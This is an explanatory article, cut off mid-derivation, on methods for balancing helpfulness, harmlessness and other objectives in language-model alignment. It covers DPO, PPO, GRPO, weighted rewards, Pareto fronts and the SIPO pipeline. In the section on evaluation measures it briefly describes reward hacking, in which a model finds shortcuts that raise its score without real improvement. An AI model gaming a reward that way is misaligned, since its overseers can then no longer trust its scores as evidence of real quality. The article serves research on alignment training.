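# Methods for balancing multiple objectives in language model alignment

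## The problem of training one model for several objectives

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the text of a very large corpus, then train it again so that its answers suit its users. This later stage, alignment, rarely has a single goal. Developers want answers that are helpful, harmless, truthful and short, and training for one of these qualities often damages another. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report of an "alignment tax", a loss in some abilities that came with gains in others. Multi-objective alignment trains a model for several such qualities together, treating each as an objective with its own score.

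Suppose a user writes that he has locked his keys in his car and asks how to open the door. Answer A explains how to wedge the door frame apart and reach the unlock button with a long rod. Answer B declines to give instructions and recommends a breakdown service. An annotator who judges only helpfulness picks A, while one who judges only harmlessness picks B because the instructions would work equally well for a thief.

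A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, with a label for which one is better on a given objective. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls it a preference conflict when two objectives favour different responses. In one safety dataset that the paper examined, more than half of the pairs had such conflicts.

Asking annotators which answer is better overall does not remove the conflict. Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) point out in *Panacea* that people may agree on which answer is more helpful and which is safer, but still disagree about which is better overall because they weigh the two qualities differently. A single overall label does not record those weights, so the disagreement looks like noise in the data. Most of the methods below therefore keep a separate label or score for each objective and combine them later with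 an explicit rule.

### Scores, weights and dominance

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the response's score on one objective. Developers usually build it from the language model itself, with an extra layer on top, and train it on preference pairs. The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a gap between two scores into a probability of preference:

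$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt and r is the reward. If two responses have equal rewards, annotators are equally likely to prefer either one. A gap of one gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of two gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps.

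With one reward model per objective, a developer needs a rule for combining scores. The usual rule is a weighting: non-negative numbers w₁, w₂ and so on, summing to one, that fix how much each objective counts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, write the resulting training goal in its standard form:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

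The policy π is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses y. The reference π_ref is the model before this stage, normally after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learned to reproduce chosen responses. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Without the penalty, the model could drift to odd responses on which the reward models are no longer accurate, or produce only a few high-scoring responses. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) uses the same objective but allows any measure of deviation in place of KL.

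The weights can be misleading, because an objective's influence on the combined score also depends on how widely its scores vary. If harmlessness scores range over twenty points and helpfulness scores over two, weighting each by one half makes the combined score depend almost entirely on harmlessness.

For KL, the best policy has an exact formula, which Rafailov and colleagues give for a single reward and which carries over to a weighted sum:

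$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big)$$

Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's weighted score. One extra point makes a response 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β = 0.1.

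Trained models, or policies, can be compared without weighting the objectives by checking whether one dominates another. A policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy that no other dominates is Pareto optimal, and the scores of all such policies form the Pareto front. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with five options that score (0.1, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2), (0.3, 0.5), (0.8, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.2) on two objectives. The option at (0.8, 0.7) dominates all the others, so choosing it involves no trade-off. In alignment, the front usually contains many points, so someone has to choose which trade-off to accept.

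Training by small steps can only be expected to reach a Pareto-critical point, where no small change to the model's parameters improves all objectives at once. Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto critical, but the converse is false, because a larger change to the parameters may still improve some objectives without worsening the others.

### DPO and the conflicting pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best policy round, so that it expresses the reward through the policy: apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of a response equals β times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The extra term drops out of any gap between two responses. The language model's own probabilities can therefore stand in for the reward model, and the loss for a pair with preferred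 response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\Big)$$

Lowering this loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The gradient is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves.

Now take the two answers about the locked car. Write m for the expression inside the large brackets with A as the preferred answer, so that m measures how far training has moved the model towards A. The helpfulness loss is −log σ(m). Harmlessness reverses the pair, which flips the sign, and its loss is −log σ(−m). One falls as m grows and the other rises. The simplest multi-objective version of DPO adds the two losses with weights w for helpfulness and 1 − w for harmlessness, and the slope of the sum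 with respect to m comes to

$$-w\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) + (1-w)\,\sigma(m) \;=\; \sigma(m) - w$$

At the start of training, the model equals the reference, so m is zero and σ(m) is one half. With equal weights, the two gradients then cancel exactly, and the pair contributes nothing to the update.

Li and colleagues describe one loss as the negative of the other, which is a simplification. Both losses are positive, and both start at 0.69. Their gradients point in opposite directions but are equal in size only when m is zero. If training on other pairs has pushed the model towards A, so that m = 1, the harmlessness gradient is larger (0.73 against 0.27). With equal weights, the conflicting pair therefore pulls the model back towards the balance it had at the start.

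A conflicting pair is more useful when the weights are unequal. The slope of the weighted loss is zero where σ(m) = w, so a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness leads to m = 1.39, a moderate lean towards A. When both objectives favour A, the weighted loss is −log σ(m) whatever the weights are, so only conflicting pairs carry information about how the model should respond to a change in weights. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), a study of which pairs are worth labelling, reports a finding that fits this. Its selection method picked many conflicting pairs without a rule favouring them, and the paper concludes, from a comparison with a variant that excluded them, that informative conflicts can improve training.

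Preference labels lose information because they record which answer won but not by how much. Suppose answer A is far more helpful than answer B and only slightly riskier. Reward models can capture the size of each difference, so weighting their scores equally favors A, whereas a helpfulness label for A and a safety label for B produce a tie. Several later methods try to avoid such ties by building better pairs, dropping conflicting ones, or correcting the combined gradient.

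### PPO and GRPO in outline

In reinforcement learning, the model produces a batch of responses, called rollouts, and reward models score them. An update then makes the better ones more likely, and the updated model produces the next batch. The size and direction of each update depend on the advantage, which is how much better or worse than expected a rollout scored.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. Its central device limits how far one batch can move the policy. For each token, PPO computes the ratio ρ between the token's probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that wrote it, and maximises

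$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

where Â is the advantage and ε is typically 0.2. Once a token with positive advantage has become 1.2 times as likely, raising it further earns nothing. On seven robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best run 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82. The same method with no limit of any kind averaged −0.39.

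PPO trains a value model alongside the policy to estimate the reward a response will receive. For language models, this takes a lot of memory and compute because the value model is typically about as large as the policy. It is also awkward because the value model must make a prediction at every token, while the reward usually arrives only at the last one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value model. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses with rewards of 2, 4, 4 and 6 have advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and every token in a response gets that response's advantage. Because the training signal comes entirely from comparing responses to the same prompt, GRPO tends to need many more samples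 per prompt than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

Neither algorithm has a specific mechanism for handling several objectives. The scores are usually combined into a weighted sum that serves as the reward, which has its own side effects in GRPO.

### What a weighted sum can and cannot reach

Weighted sums are often criticized in this literature. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang et al., 2025) says that fixed weights "provably" fail on some Pareto fronts, and *ParetoHqD* (2025) calls them fundamentally unsuitable where the front is concave.

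Suppose three answers to the locked-car question are scored on helpfulness and harmlessness. Full instructions score (10, 0), a flat refusal scores (0, 10), and a compromise that names the general method and refers the user to a professional for the rest scores (4, 4). Neither of the other answers dominates the compromise. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the weighted scores are 10w for the instructions, 10(1 − w) for the refusal and 4 for the compromise. Either the instructions or the refusal always scores at least 5, so the compromise never ranks first under any weighting.

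With two objectives, maximizing a weighted sum of scores is equivalent to sliding a straight line, whose slope is fixed by the weights, in from outside the set of attainable scores until it touches the set. The line cannot reach points inside a dent in the set's boundary, so no choice of weights selects those trade-offs.

The critics are right about a model that always gives the same answer, but a language model can vary its answers. If it gives the full instructions half the time and refuses the other half, its average score is (5, 5), which is better on both objectives than the compromise's (4, 4). The compromise is therefore not on the Pareto front when the policy can randomise, and maximising a weighted sum correctly excludes it. If the compromise had scored (6, 6), equal weights would have selected it.

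Qiu and colleagues prove the general result that, when policies may be stochastic, the attainable average scores form a convex polytope, a shape without dents, and the policies that maximise some weighting with all weights positive are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones. They also show that this result fails for deterministic policies. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that, for the decision problems in its title, mixing at most K deterministic policies is enough for K objectives. With two objectives, this is a mixture like the one above. Zhong and colleagues reach the same conclusion for language models, provided that the model can represent every distribution over responses and that training finds the optimum for every weighting. They call these conditions easy to satisfy, which seems optimistic for a network trained through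 a small adapter for a limited number of steps.

The "provable" failure therefore holds for restricted families of policies. Lu and colleagues argue that this restriction matters in practice because the mapping from a network's parameters to its scores is highly non-convex. However, this non-convexity does not by itself determine the shape of the front. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) studies the KL-regularised problem, which is also non-convex in the policy, and shows that a change of variables makes it convex. Under the paper's conditions, each weighting has exactly one solution, and sweeping the weights reaches the whole front.

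Lu and colleagues do have evidence about training. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on mathematics problems with GRPO, multiplying the reward by a factor that grew whenever a checkpoint extended the front. Under weights that favoured accuracy, average accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and responses shrank from 701 tokens to 619. Under equal weights, accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.825. They also observe that some objectives saturate early but continue to absorb updates, which is a good reason to vary the weights during training whether or not the front has dents.

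The restricted case is realistic in one setting, where a method generates several responses, keeps the one with the highest weighted score and fine-tunes on it. Such a method picks from a finite list, so averaging cannot recover the compromise response, which never enters the training data. *ParetoHqD* works in this setting, and its criticism holds for data selection.

An average of (5, 5) may not be a result anyone wants, because no user receives a (5, 5) answer. Half receive burglary instructions and half receive a refusal. *gTLO* (2022), a paper on reinforcement learning with non-linear scores, distinguishes scoring the average outcome from averaging the score of each outcome. Suppose an answer is only as good as its weaker quality. If we apply this rule to the averages, the coin toss scores 5 and the compromise 4. If we apply it to each answer and then average, the coin toss scores 0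 and the compromise still scores 4. A weighted sum cannot express this difference because it gives the same result in either order. For developers who care about every single response, as they presumably do with harmful ones, this is a better objection to weighted sums than the one about geometry.

It can also be difficult to control the trade-off by adjusting the weights. If the compromise is removed, every mixture of instructions and refusal lies on a straight line. Without a KL penalty, all the mixtures then score the same at equal weights, and any other weighting makes one of the two extremes optimal. Qiu and colleagues discuss this case and recommend minimizing the Tchebycheff score instead, which is the largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable value on any objective. The KL penalty also breaks the tie, but the mixture then changes unevenly with the weights. With β = 1 and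 a reference model that gives each answer half the time, the trained model gives instructions 50% of the time at a helpfulness weight of 0.5, 88% at 0.6 and 98% at 0.7. Most of the front lies between weights of 0.4 and 0.6, so a developer who tries 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 will see two extremes and one point in the middle.

### Two families of methods

The methods in use differ most in where their training responses come from. *DeepSeekMath* classifies the common algorithms by whether those responses come from the model before training or from its current version during training.

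| Method | What is generated | When | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Responses that people or a stronger model write | Before training | Once |
| Rejection sampling, then SFT | Several responses per prompt; only the high scorers stay | Before training, from the starting model | Once, or once per round |
| DPO | Two responses per prompt, labelled as a pair | Before training, usually from the starting model | Once, or once per round |
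| PPO | Rollouts, scored by reward models | During training, from the current model | For every batch |
| GRPO | A group of rollouts per prompt | During training, from the current model | For every batch |

SFT, rejection sampling and DPO are the usual final steps of a data-centric pipeline, which fixes the training set before fitting the model to it. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) divides the creation of this data into three stages: generating candidate responses, judging them, and turning the judgements into a training signal such as a score or a pair. A pipeline can handle conflicting objectives at any of these stages, for instance by generating a response that beats both members of a conflicting pair, or by discarding the pair. Developers can inspect the finished dataset, reuse it and share it with others.

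PPO and GRPO are on-policy reinforcement learning methods, so they generate new responses throughout training. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 responses to each, or about nine million responses per full pass. This keeps the training data current, whereas a fixed dataset goes stale as the model changes, and the developer ends up correcting mistakes the model no longer makes. *DeepSeekMath* tested this on a model of 1.3 billion parameters by comparing fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the starting model with fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the current one. The two performed similarly at first, but the version with fresh answers did clearly better later. Both runs trained only for mathematical correctness, so the test does not show how fresh data affects trade-offs between objectives. However, Song warns that a weak model trained on its own poor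 responses may amplify its errors.

The families differ in how often they sample new training data from the model. A developer who runs DPO, samples new pairs from the resulting model, and runs DPO again has moved partway towards on-policy training, and with enough rounds the distinction would disappear.

### What the usual measures hide

One standard measure is the harmless rate, the share of responses, usually to a set of risky prompts, that a classifier or judge marks as harmless. A model that refuses everything scores 100%, so the rate means little without a helpfulness score. The harmless rate also counts a mildly careless answer and a dangerous one as equal failures.

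The win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to that of a fixed opponent, so it depends on the opponent as well as the model. The judge is now often another language model, and according to Song, researchers have found that such judges favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers from models of their own family. The preference for length matters especially here because brevity is often one of the objectives, and a model that has learned to be brief may lose to a wordier opponent for that reason. Evaluators can reduce these biases by correcting for length, showing each pair in both orders, and using a judge from a different model family.

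An average reward score takes little computation and gives one number per objective, but the model may have been trained against the same reward model used to evaluate it. Song describes reward hacking, in which a model finds shortcuts that raise the score without real improvement, and a rising score alone cannot rule this out. The average also hides the spread of scores. A model that gives burglary instructions or refuses with equal probability still averages 5 on both objectives.

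To show a trade-off, researchers train or steer a model under several weightings and plot one point for each, with an objective on each axis. They usually claim that one method's curve lies outside another's. Lu and colleagues warn that better average scores across a front do not guarantee Pareto optimality. The plotted curve shows only the best trade-offs a method found, and lines drawn between the points can suggest trade-offs that nobody has trained a model to make. Jiang and colleagues show that evenly spaced weights generally give unevenly spaced points, so parts of the front may go unexplored.

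Some papers summarize the plot by its hypervolume, the area that the points dominate above a chosen reference point. The choice of reference point can reverse which set of points scores higher. With the reference point at (0, 0), the pair of extremes at (10, 0) and (0, 10) has a hypervolume of 0, and the compromise at (4, 4) has 16. With the reference point at (−5, −5), the extremes have 125 and the compromise has 81.

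Finally, a short front may reflect the objectives more than the method. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) includes a way to check this without training, which is to score the starting model's responses with both reward models and count how often the two put a pair of responses in the same order. On dialogue, the reward models systematically disagreed, so gains on one objective usually came with losses on the other. On a summarisation task, agreement was close to the 50% expected by chance, so the objectives were largely unrelated. With one pair of summarisation rewards, the paper's own method gave nearly identical responses under every weighting, and its front shrank to a single point. Training a separate model for each weighting spread the points only slightly.

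## Sampling, refining and filtering responses: SIPO

When answer A is more helpful but answer B is more harmless, a developer can look for an answer C that beats both of them on both objectives. C is then preferred to A and to B on either objective, so DPO can train on these two new pairs without opposing gradients. Li and colleagues used this idea in a data-centric pipeline called Self-Improvement towards Pareto Optimality (SIPO). The model writes the new answers itself, so the pipeline needs no extra human labels and no stronger model to copy.

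### How common conflicts are and what they do

BeaverTails is a dataset of safety-related questions in which each pair of answers has one label for the more helpful answer and another for the more harmless one. The two labels favor different answers in 53.8% of pairs, so a developer has contradictory labels on most of the data. Random labels would conflict half the time, so this figure suggests only a slight tendency for the more helpful answer to be the less harmless one.

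HelpSteer, a dataset about general helpfulness, scores responses on five qualities, including correctness and verbosity (where more detail counts as better). Conflicts are rarer in this dataset, occurring in 11.9% of pairs with three objectives, 15.9% with four and 17.9% with five. The rate rises with the number of objectives because a pair counts as conflicting if any two objectives disagree.

To test whether conflicts hurt performance, Li and colleagues drew equal-sized training sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. They trained Alpaca-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model, on each set with two methods. DPO soups trains one model per objective and averages their parameters. Multi-objective DPO (MODPO) first trains a DPO model on one objective, then uses that model's implied rewards to adjust the DPO loss for the other. With both methods and on both datasets, the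 front fell as the share of conflicts rose. With DPO soups and 90% conflicting pairs, it was close to the model's scores before alignment. The decline was larger for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity, and it also appeared in a run with LLaMA-2-7B, a stronger model.

The decline is clear, but the proposed explanation, contradictory optimization targets, fits only some of the methods. In DPO soups, each specialist sees the labels for only one objective, so no update contains opposing gradients. From every conflicting pair, the helpfulness specialist learns to prefer the less harmless answer, while the harmlessness specialist learns the opposite preference. Averaging the two models' weights then undoes much of what each has learned.

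The experiment also confounds adding conflicting pairs with removing pairs on which the objectives agree, because the training sets are equal in size. When 90% of pairs conflict, only a tenth of the data still trains the model towards answers that are better on both objectives. Worse results could therefore come from either change. Adding conflicting pairs to a fixed set of agreeing ones would separate the two effects.

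Removing conflicts also narrowed the range of trade-offs between the two ends of the front. Li and colleagues conjecture that the data had become less versatile. For DPO soups, the reason is simpler. Without conflicts, the two specialists train on identical labels, so changing the weights has almost no effect. The narrower range is one argument for repairing conflicting pairs rather than discarding them. The other is that discarding them would remove more than half of BeaverTails.

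### Mixing two specialists one token at a time

SIPO first uses ordinary DPO to train one copy of the model on the helpfulness labels and another on the harmlessness labels, including pairs where the two labels conflict. It then generates new answers from these two specialist models under a range of weightings, using multi-objective decoding (MOD), which Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*. MOD combines the two models' probabilities for each next token without changing their parameters.

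The rule follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If each specialist π_k is optimal for its own objective, we can express the rewards in that formula through the specialists' own probabilities, as in DPO:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\prod_k \left(\frac{\pi_k(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{w_k} \;=\; \prod_k \pi_k(y|x)^{w_k}$$

The reference model cancels because the weights sum to one. Training on the weighted reward would therefore ideally produce a weighted geometric mean of the specialists, so that policy can be obtained without further training.

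This result concerns whole responses, and no one can compute the product for every possible response. Shi and colleagues therefore apply it greedily: at each step, MOD picks the token with the highest product of weighted probabilities. Suppose an answer about the locked car has reached the words "First, you should", and the specialists give these probabilities to three possible continuations (the numbers are invented):

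| Next word | Helpfulness specialist | Harmlessness specialist | Product, equal weights | Product, 0.8 on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wedge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| check | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| call | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

With equal weights, the next word is "check", perhaps to suggest trying the other doors, although neither specialist ranks that word first. The geometric mean gives a low score to any token that has a very low probability under either specialist. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the next word is "wedge". The greedy step is an approximation, since a word that suits both specialists may lead to a sentence that suits neither.

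MOD itself works reasonably well. Shi and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B specialists for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour with PPO. At equal weights, MOD achieved 12.8% more overall reward than averaging the specialists' parameters. Training a new model with PPO for a given weighting gave a better balance between harmlessness and humour, but a developer must repeat this for every weighting. MODPO also slightly outperformed MOD on BeaverTails with Alpaca-7B. Li and colleagues found the reverse with LLaMA-2-7B, so the ranking seems to depend on the model or the set-up.

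Skipping the training means that every specialist has to run for every token. The specialists must also share a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Take the locked-car question, with its full instructions (A) and its refusal (B), as a conflicting pair from the training data.

In the sampling stage, MOD generates one draft under each weighting. The draft with the most weight on helpfulness will look like A, and the one with the most weight on harmlessness will look like B. A draft with a weighting between these might suggest trying the other doors and then describe in general terms how a locksmith opens a car.

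Refinement consists of a review and a rewrite. For BeaverTails, the review prompt calls for three concise suggestions that would make the response safer and more helpful, and includes two worked examples and a hint about what a good answer looks like. A review of the middle draft might suggest mentioning a spare key or the manufacturer's phone app, explaining what a locksmith will charge, and leaving out the tools. The two specialists then rewrite the draft following the review, with the same weighting that produced the draft.

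SIPO is designed to mix the specialists for the review as well, but Li and colleagues noticed that different weightings produced similar reviews. They therefore used only the harmlessness specialist to write reviews for BeaverTails and only the correctness specialist for HelpSteer.

In one example from the paper, refinement amounts to a light edit. The prompt asks what the United States should do to prevent people on welfare from having children. The draft proposes family support, tax credits for people who delay having children, and access to contraception. The review recommends avoiding restrictions on reproductive choice, addressing the causes of poverty, and giving people resources to make informed decisions, but the draft already largely covered the last two. The rewrite adds an opening sentence saying that people have the right to make their own reproductive choices without government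 interference. The rest is nearly word for word the same, and it still offers family support "in order to prevent people on welfare from having kids". Li and colleagues reasonably credit the new sentence with making the response less harmful, but it contradicts the sentence after it.

SIPO then filters the rewritten answers together with the unrevised drafts, so some of the answers it selects were never rewritten. Six models estimate each candidate's reward: the two specialists, and four blends of their parameters with helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A candidate passes only if it outscores both A and B under all six models. If several candidates pass, the one with the highest average reward becomes C.

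The four blends add little to the two specialists. An answer that beats A on both objectives also beats it on any weighted average of the two, so if blending parameters averaged the rewards exactly, using the specialists alone would produce the same result. The blends can only detect cases where the estimates are inconsistent.

The test is very strict. If A scores 10 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and B the reverse, C must score above 10 on both. Even an answer at (9, 9) fails, though most developers would be glad to train on it. Our middle draft passes only if its advice about spare keys and locksmiths counts as more useful than instructions for forcing the door, and its tone as more harmless than a polite refusal. It can pass when the two original responses are mediocre. When the conflict lies in the request itself, as with someone who really wants to break into a car, there may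 be no answer that passes, in which case SIPO drops the prompt.

If C passes, it forms two new preference pairs, C over A and C over B. Each specialist trains on these pairs in a second round of DPO, with its own first-round version as the reference. The loss also has a small term that directly raises the probability of C, to prevent forgetting. Both specialists now train on the same pairs with the same labels, so any difference between them must come from the first round and the training settings. On BeaverTails, for instance, the harmlessness specialist's learning rate was ten times the other's.

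SIPO still produces two models. To answer a user, it normally mixes these retrained specialists with MOD, using the weighting the developer has chosen.

### The missing reference model in the reward formula

There is a puzzle about how the filter estimates rewards. It uses the rewards implied by the DPO models, but the formula in the paper leaves out the reference model:

$$\hat r_i(x,y) = \beta \log \pi_i(y|x) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

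Z(x) cancels out of the comparison, but the missing reference affects it. Each extra token lowers the probability of the whole response, so the formula penalises length. If every token has a log-probability of −1 and β = 0.1, a response of 100 tokens scores −10 and one of 200 tokens scores −20, whatever their quality. The formula would also favour text to which the model assigns high probability, and so would favour the model's own drafts over answers from the dataset.

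The official code, in zyttt-coder's GitHub repository *SIPO*, includes commands that pass the SFT model and the two specialists to both filtering scripts. The scripts could therefore subtract the reference term, as the correct formula requires, but the commands don't prove that they do. The scripts would need the SFT model under either formula because the specialists are adapters, small sets of extra parameters that only work on top of that model.

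Other evidence suggests a misprint. The paper's DPO losses are also missing logarithms, and training on them as printed would be a different method. On HelpSteer, the selected responses scored higher on verbosity than the originals. That is hard to achieve with a filter that penalizes every token, although the model's own drafts may be predictable enough to make up for their length. Anyone who reimplements SIPO should include the reference model rather than follow the printed formula.

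### What SIPO gained

The main experiments used LLaMA-2-7B after supervised fine-tuning. The objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness on BeaverTails, and correctness and verbosity on HelpSteer. Each method produced a front from six weightings, which gave one objective a weight of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Publicly released reward models, which were not used in the filter, scored the answers to 500 test questions for BeaverTails and 188 for HelpSteer.

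The HelpSteer training set had a conflict rate several times that of the original dataset, where 12% to 18% of pairs conflict. After the removal of ties and over-long answers, it had 970 pairs, and SIPO worked on 582 conflicting ones, exactly 60%. The dataset's name in zyttt-coder's commands also ends in "0.6". A developer with ordinary HelpSteer data should therefore expect fewer conflicts to repair.

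SIPO's Pareto front lay outside those of all the other methods on both datasets. MOD came second, ahead of MODPO, DPO soups and the plain weighted sum of DPO losses. The comparison with MOD is the most informative because SIPO also uses MOD to generate answers, so the two differ only in the second round of training. On BeaverTails, SIPO's average gain over MOD across the weightings was 2.1 points of helpfulness reward and 3.0 points of harmlessness reward. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvement as mostly in helpfulness, presumably because harmlessness scores vary over a wider range. Both objectives also improved on HelpSteer, but by less.

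SIPO's new pairs also helped when the final step combined the specialists by parameter averaging instead of MOD, so the benefit doesn't depend on MOD. Alpaca-7B's 512-token context is too short for the review prompts, but a version of SIPO without refinement still beat every baseline on BeaverTails with that model.

To test what each stage contributes, Li and colleagues removed refinement in one experiment and, in another, replaced the filter with a random choice of the same number of refined responses. Both changes lowered the Pareto front, and replacing the filter lowered it more on both datasets. On HelpSteer, the version without the filter fell below MOD at some weightings, where a second round on unfiltered answers was therefore worse than no second round. Refinement mattered more on HelpSteer than on BeaverTails, which makes sense if most rewrites are light edits, because adding detail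 to an answer is an easy way to raise its verbosity.

A further test varied the training pairs. SIPO trains the model to prefer a new response, C, over both original responses, W and L, where W is the better of the two on a given objective. A second round of training on W over L alone, with no new responses, gave the worst results and fell below MOD on HelpSteer. This rules out longer training as the sole reason for SIPO's gains. Training on C over W and W over L also did worse than SIPO, probably because W over L brings back the conflict between objectives. Training on C over W alone matched SIPO on BeaverTails but not on HelpSteer.

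### How good the selected answers are

Li and colleagues call C "Pareto-optimal", but the filter compares it with only two other responses, A and B. If the estimates are right, C dominates both. Other responses might still dominate C, and the pipeline doesn't look for them, so "a Pareto improvement on the original pair" would be a better description.

The estimates are often wrong. The pipeline found a passing answer for 2,102 of the 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails pairs that went into refinement (84%), and for 369 of 582 on HelpSteer (63%). These rates are surprisingly high, since an answer has to beat both originals on every objective to pass. External reward models gave the selected BeaverTails answers an average harmlessness score of −0.4, against −11.5 for the more harmless originals. But the average helpfulness score was 3.4, about 0.4 below that of the more helpful originals. If every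 selected answer had really been more helpful than both originals, this average would have risen.

Many answers therefore passed on helpfulness that should have failed, at least by the external model's standard, probably because the specialists were scoring their own outputs. A helpfulness specialist that has learned to favor a certain style will produce that style under MOD and then score it highly. This reversal did not occur on HelpSteer, where the selected answers beat the better originals on both objectives, by about 6% on correctness and 27% on verbosity.

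The second round raised the model's helpfulness even though the new answers were slightly less helpful than the best originals. The gain is measured against what the model wrote before that round, and a 7B model under mixed weights probably wrote less helpful answers than the best ones in the dataset. The new pairs also include some that rank C above B, the unhelpful original.

On data without conflicts, SIPO brought no improvement and sometimes did worse than MOD, which has no second round. This supports the diagnosis, since a method that worked merely by adding better answers should have helped there too. It also limits SIPO's use, because in a dataset where one pair in eight conflicts, SIPO has nothing to improve in most of the data.

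An untested alternative is to look for two answers, one that beats A on helpfulness and another that beats B on harmlessness, instead of a single C that beats both on everything. Such answers would be far easier to find, and the (9, 9) answer shows how much the strict filter may discard. Li and colleagues raise this option and expect it to work less well, but they leave the comparison to future work.

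A second round of the whole procedure on BeaverTails raised the helpfulness of the selected answers from 3.4 to 6.3, well above that of the original answers, and generally moved the front outwards again. The first round's shortfall in helpfulness could therefore be overcome.

SIPO would be harder to apply with more objectives, because each one adds two comparisons to the filter and MOD has to find tokens to which more specialist models assign high probability. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) tests a related decoding method on up to ten objectives. The method adjusts the weights during generation to protect whichever objective is doing worst. The reward on the worst objective fell as the number of objectives grew, both for this method and for decoding with uniform weights, partly because the minimum of a longer list tends to be lower. SIPO's main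 results all come from two objectives, where it is easiest to find a single response that wins on every objective.

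## Keeping pairs on which all objectives agree: RCS and MORA

SIPO accepts a new answer only if it beats two particular answers on every objective. A much weaker requirement also avoids contradictory labels. Any two of a model's answers to a prompt can form a pair, as long as one beats the other on every objective. *Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) builds a data-centric pipeline, Reward Consistency Sampling (RCS), on such pairs. The published version, *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), adds more baselines and a way to readmit some conflicts.

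A preference pair is reward-consistent if the preferred response y⁺ scores higher than the rejected response y⁻ on each of the k objectives:

$$r_j(x,y^+) > r_j(x,y^-) \quad \text{for every } j = 1,\dots,k$$

The two answers about the locked car fail this test in either order. Many pairs in HelpSteer2, the successor to HelpSteer, also fail it when harmlessness is added as an objective. The 2025 version of the paper reports that 40% of pairs are inconsistent, and the 2026 version reports 60%, with no explanation for the change.

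### The MODPO loss

The theoretical case for consistent pairs starts from the loss of multi-objective DPO (MODPO). *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from DPO. For example, the labels might be for helpfulness, while a reward model scores harmlessness.

Write m, as before, for β times the gap in log-probability ratios between the preferred and the rejected response. Under the best policy for a weighted reward, m equals the weighted reward gap, so with weight w on helpfulness

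$$m = w\,\Delta r_{\text{help}} + (1-w)\,\Delta r_{\text{harm}}$$

where each Δr is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and a higher r_harm means a more harmless response. Solving for the helpfulness gap and putting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives the loss:

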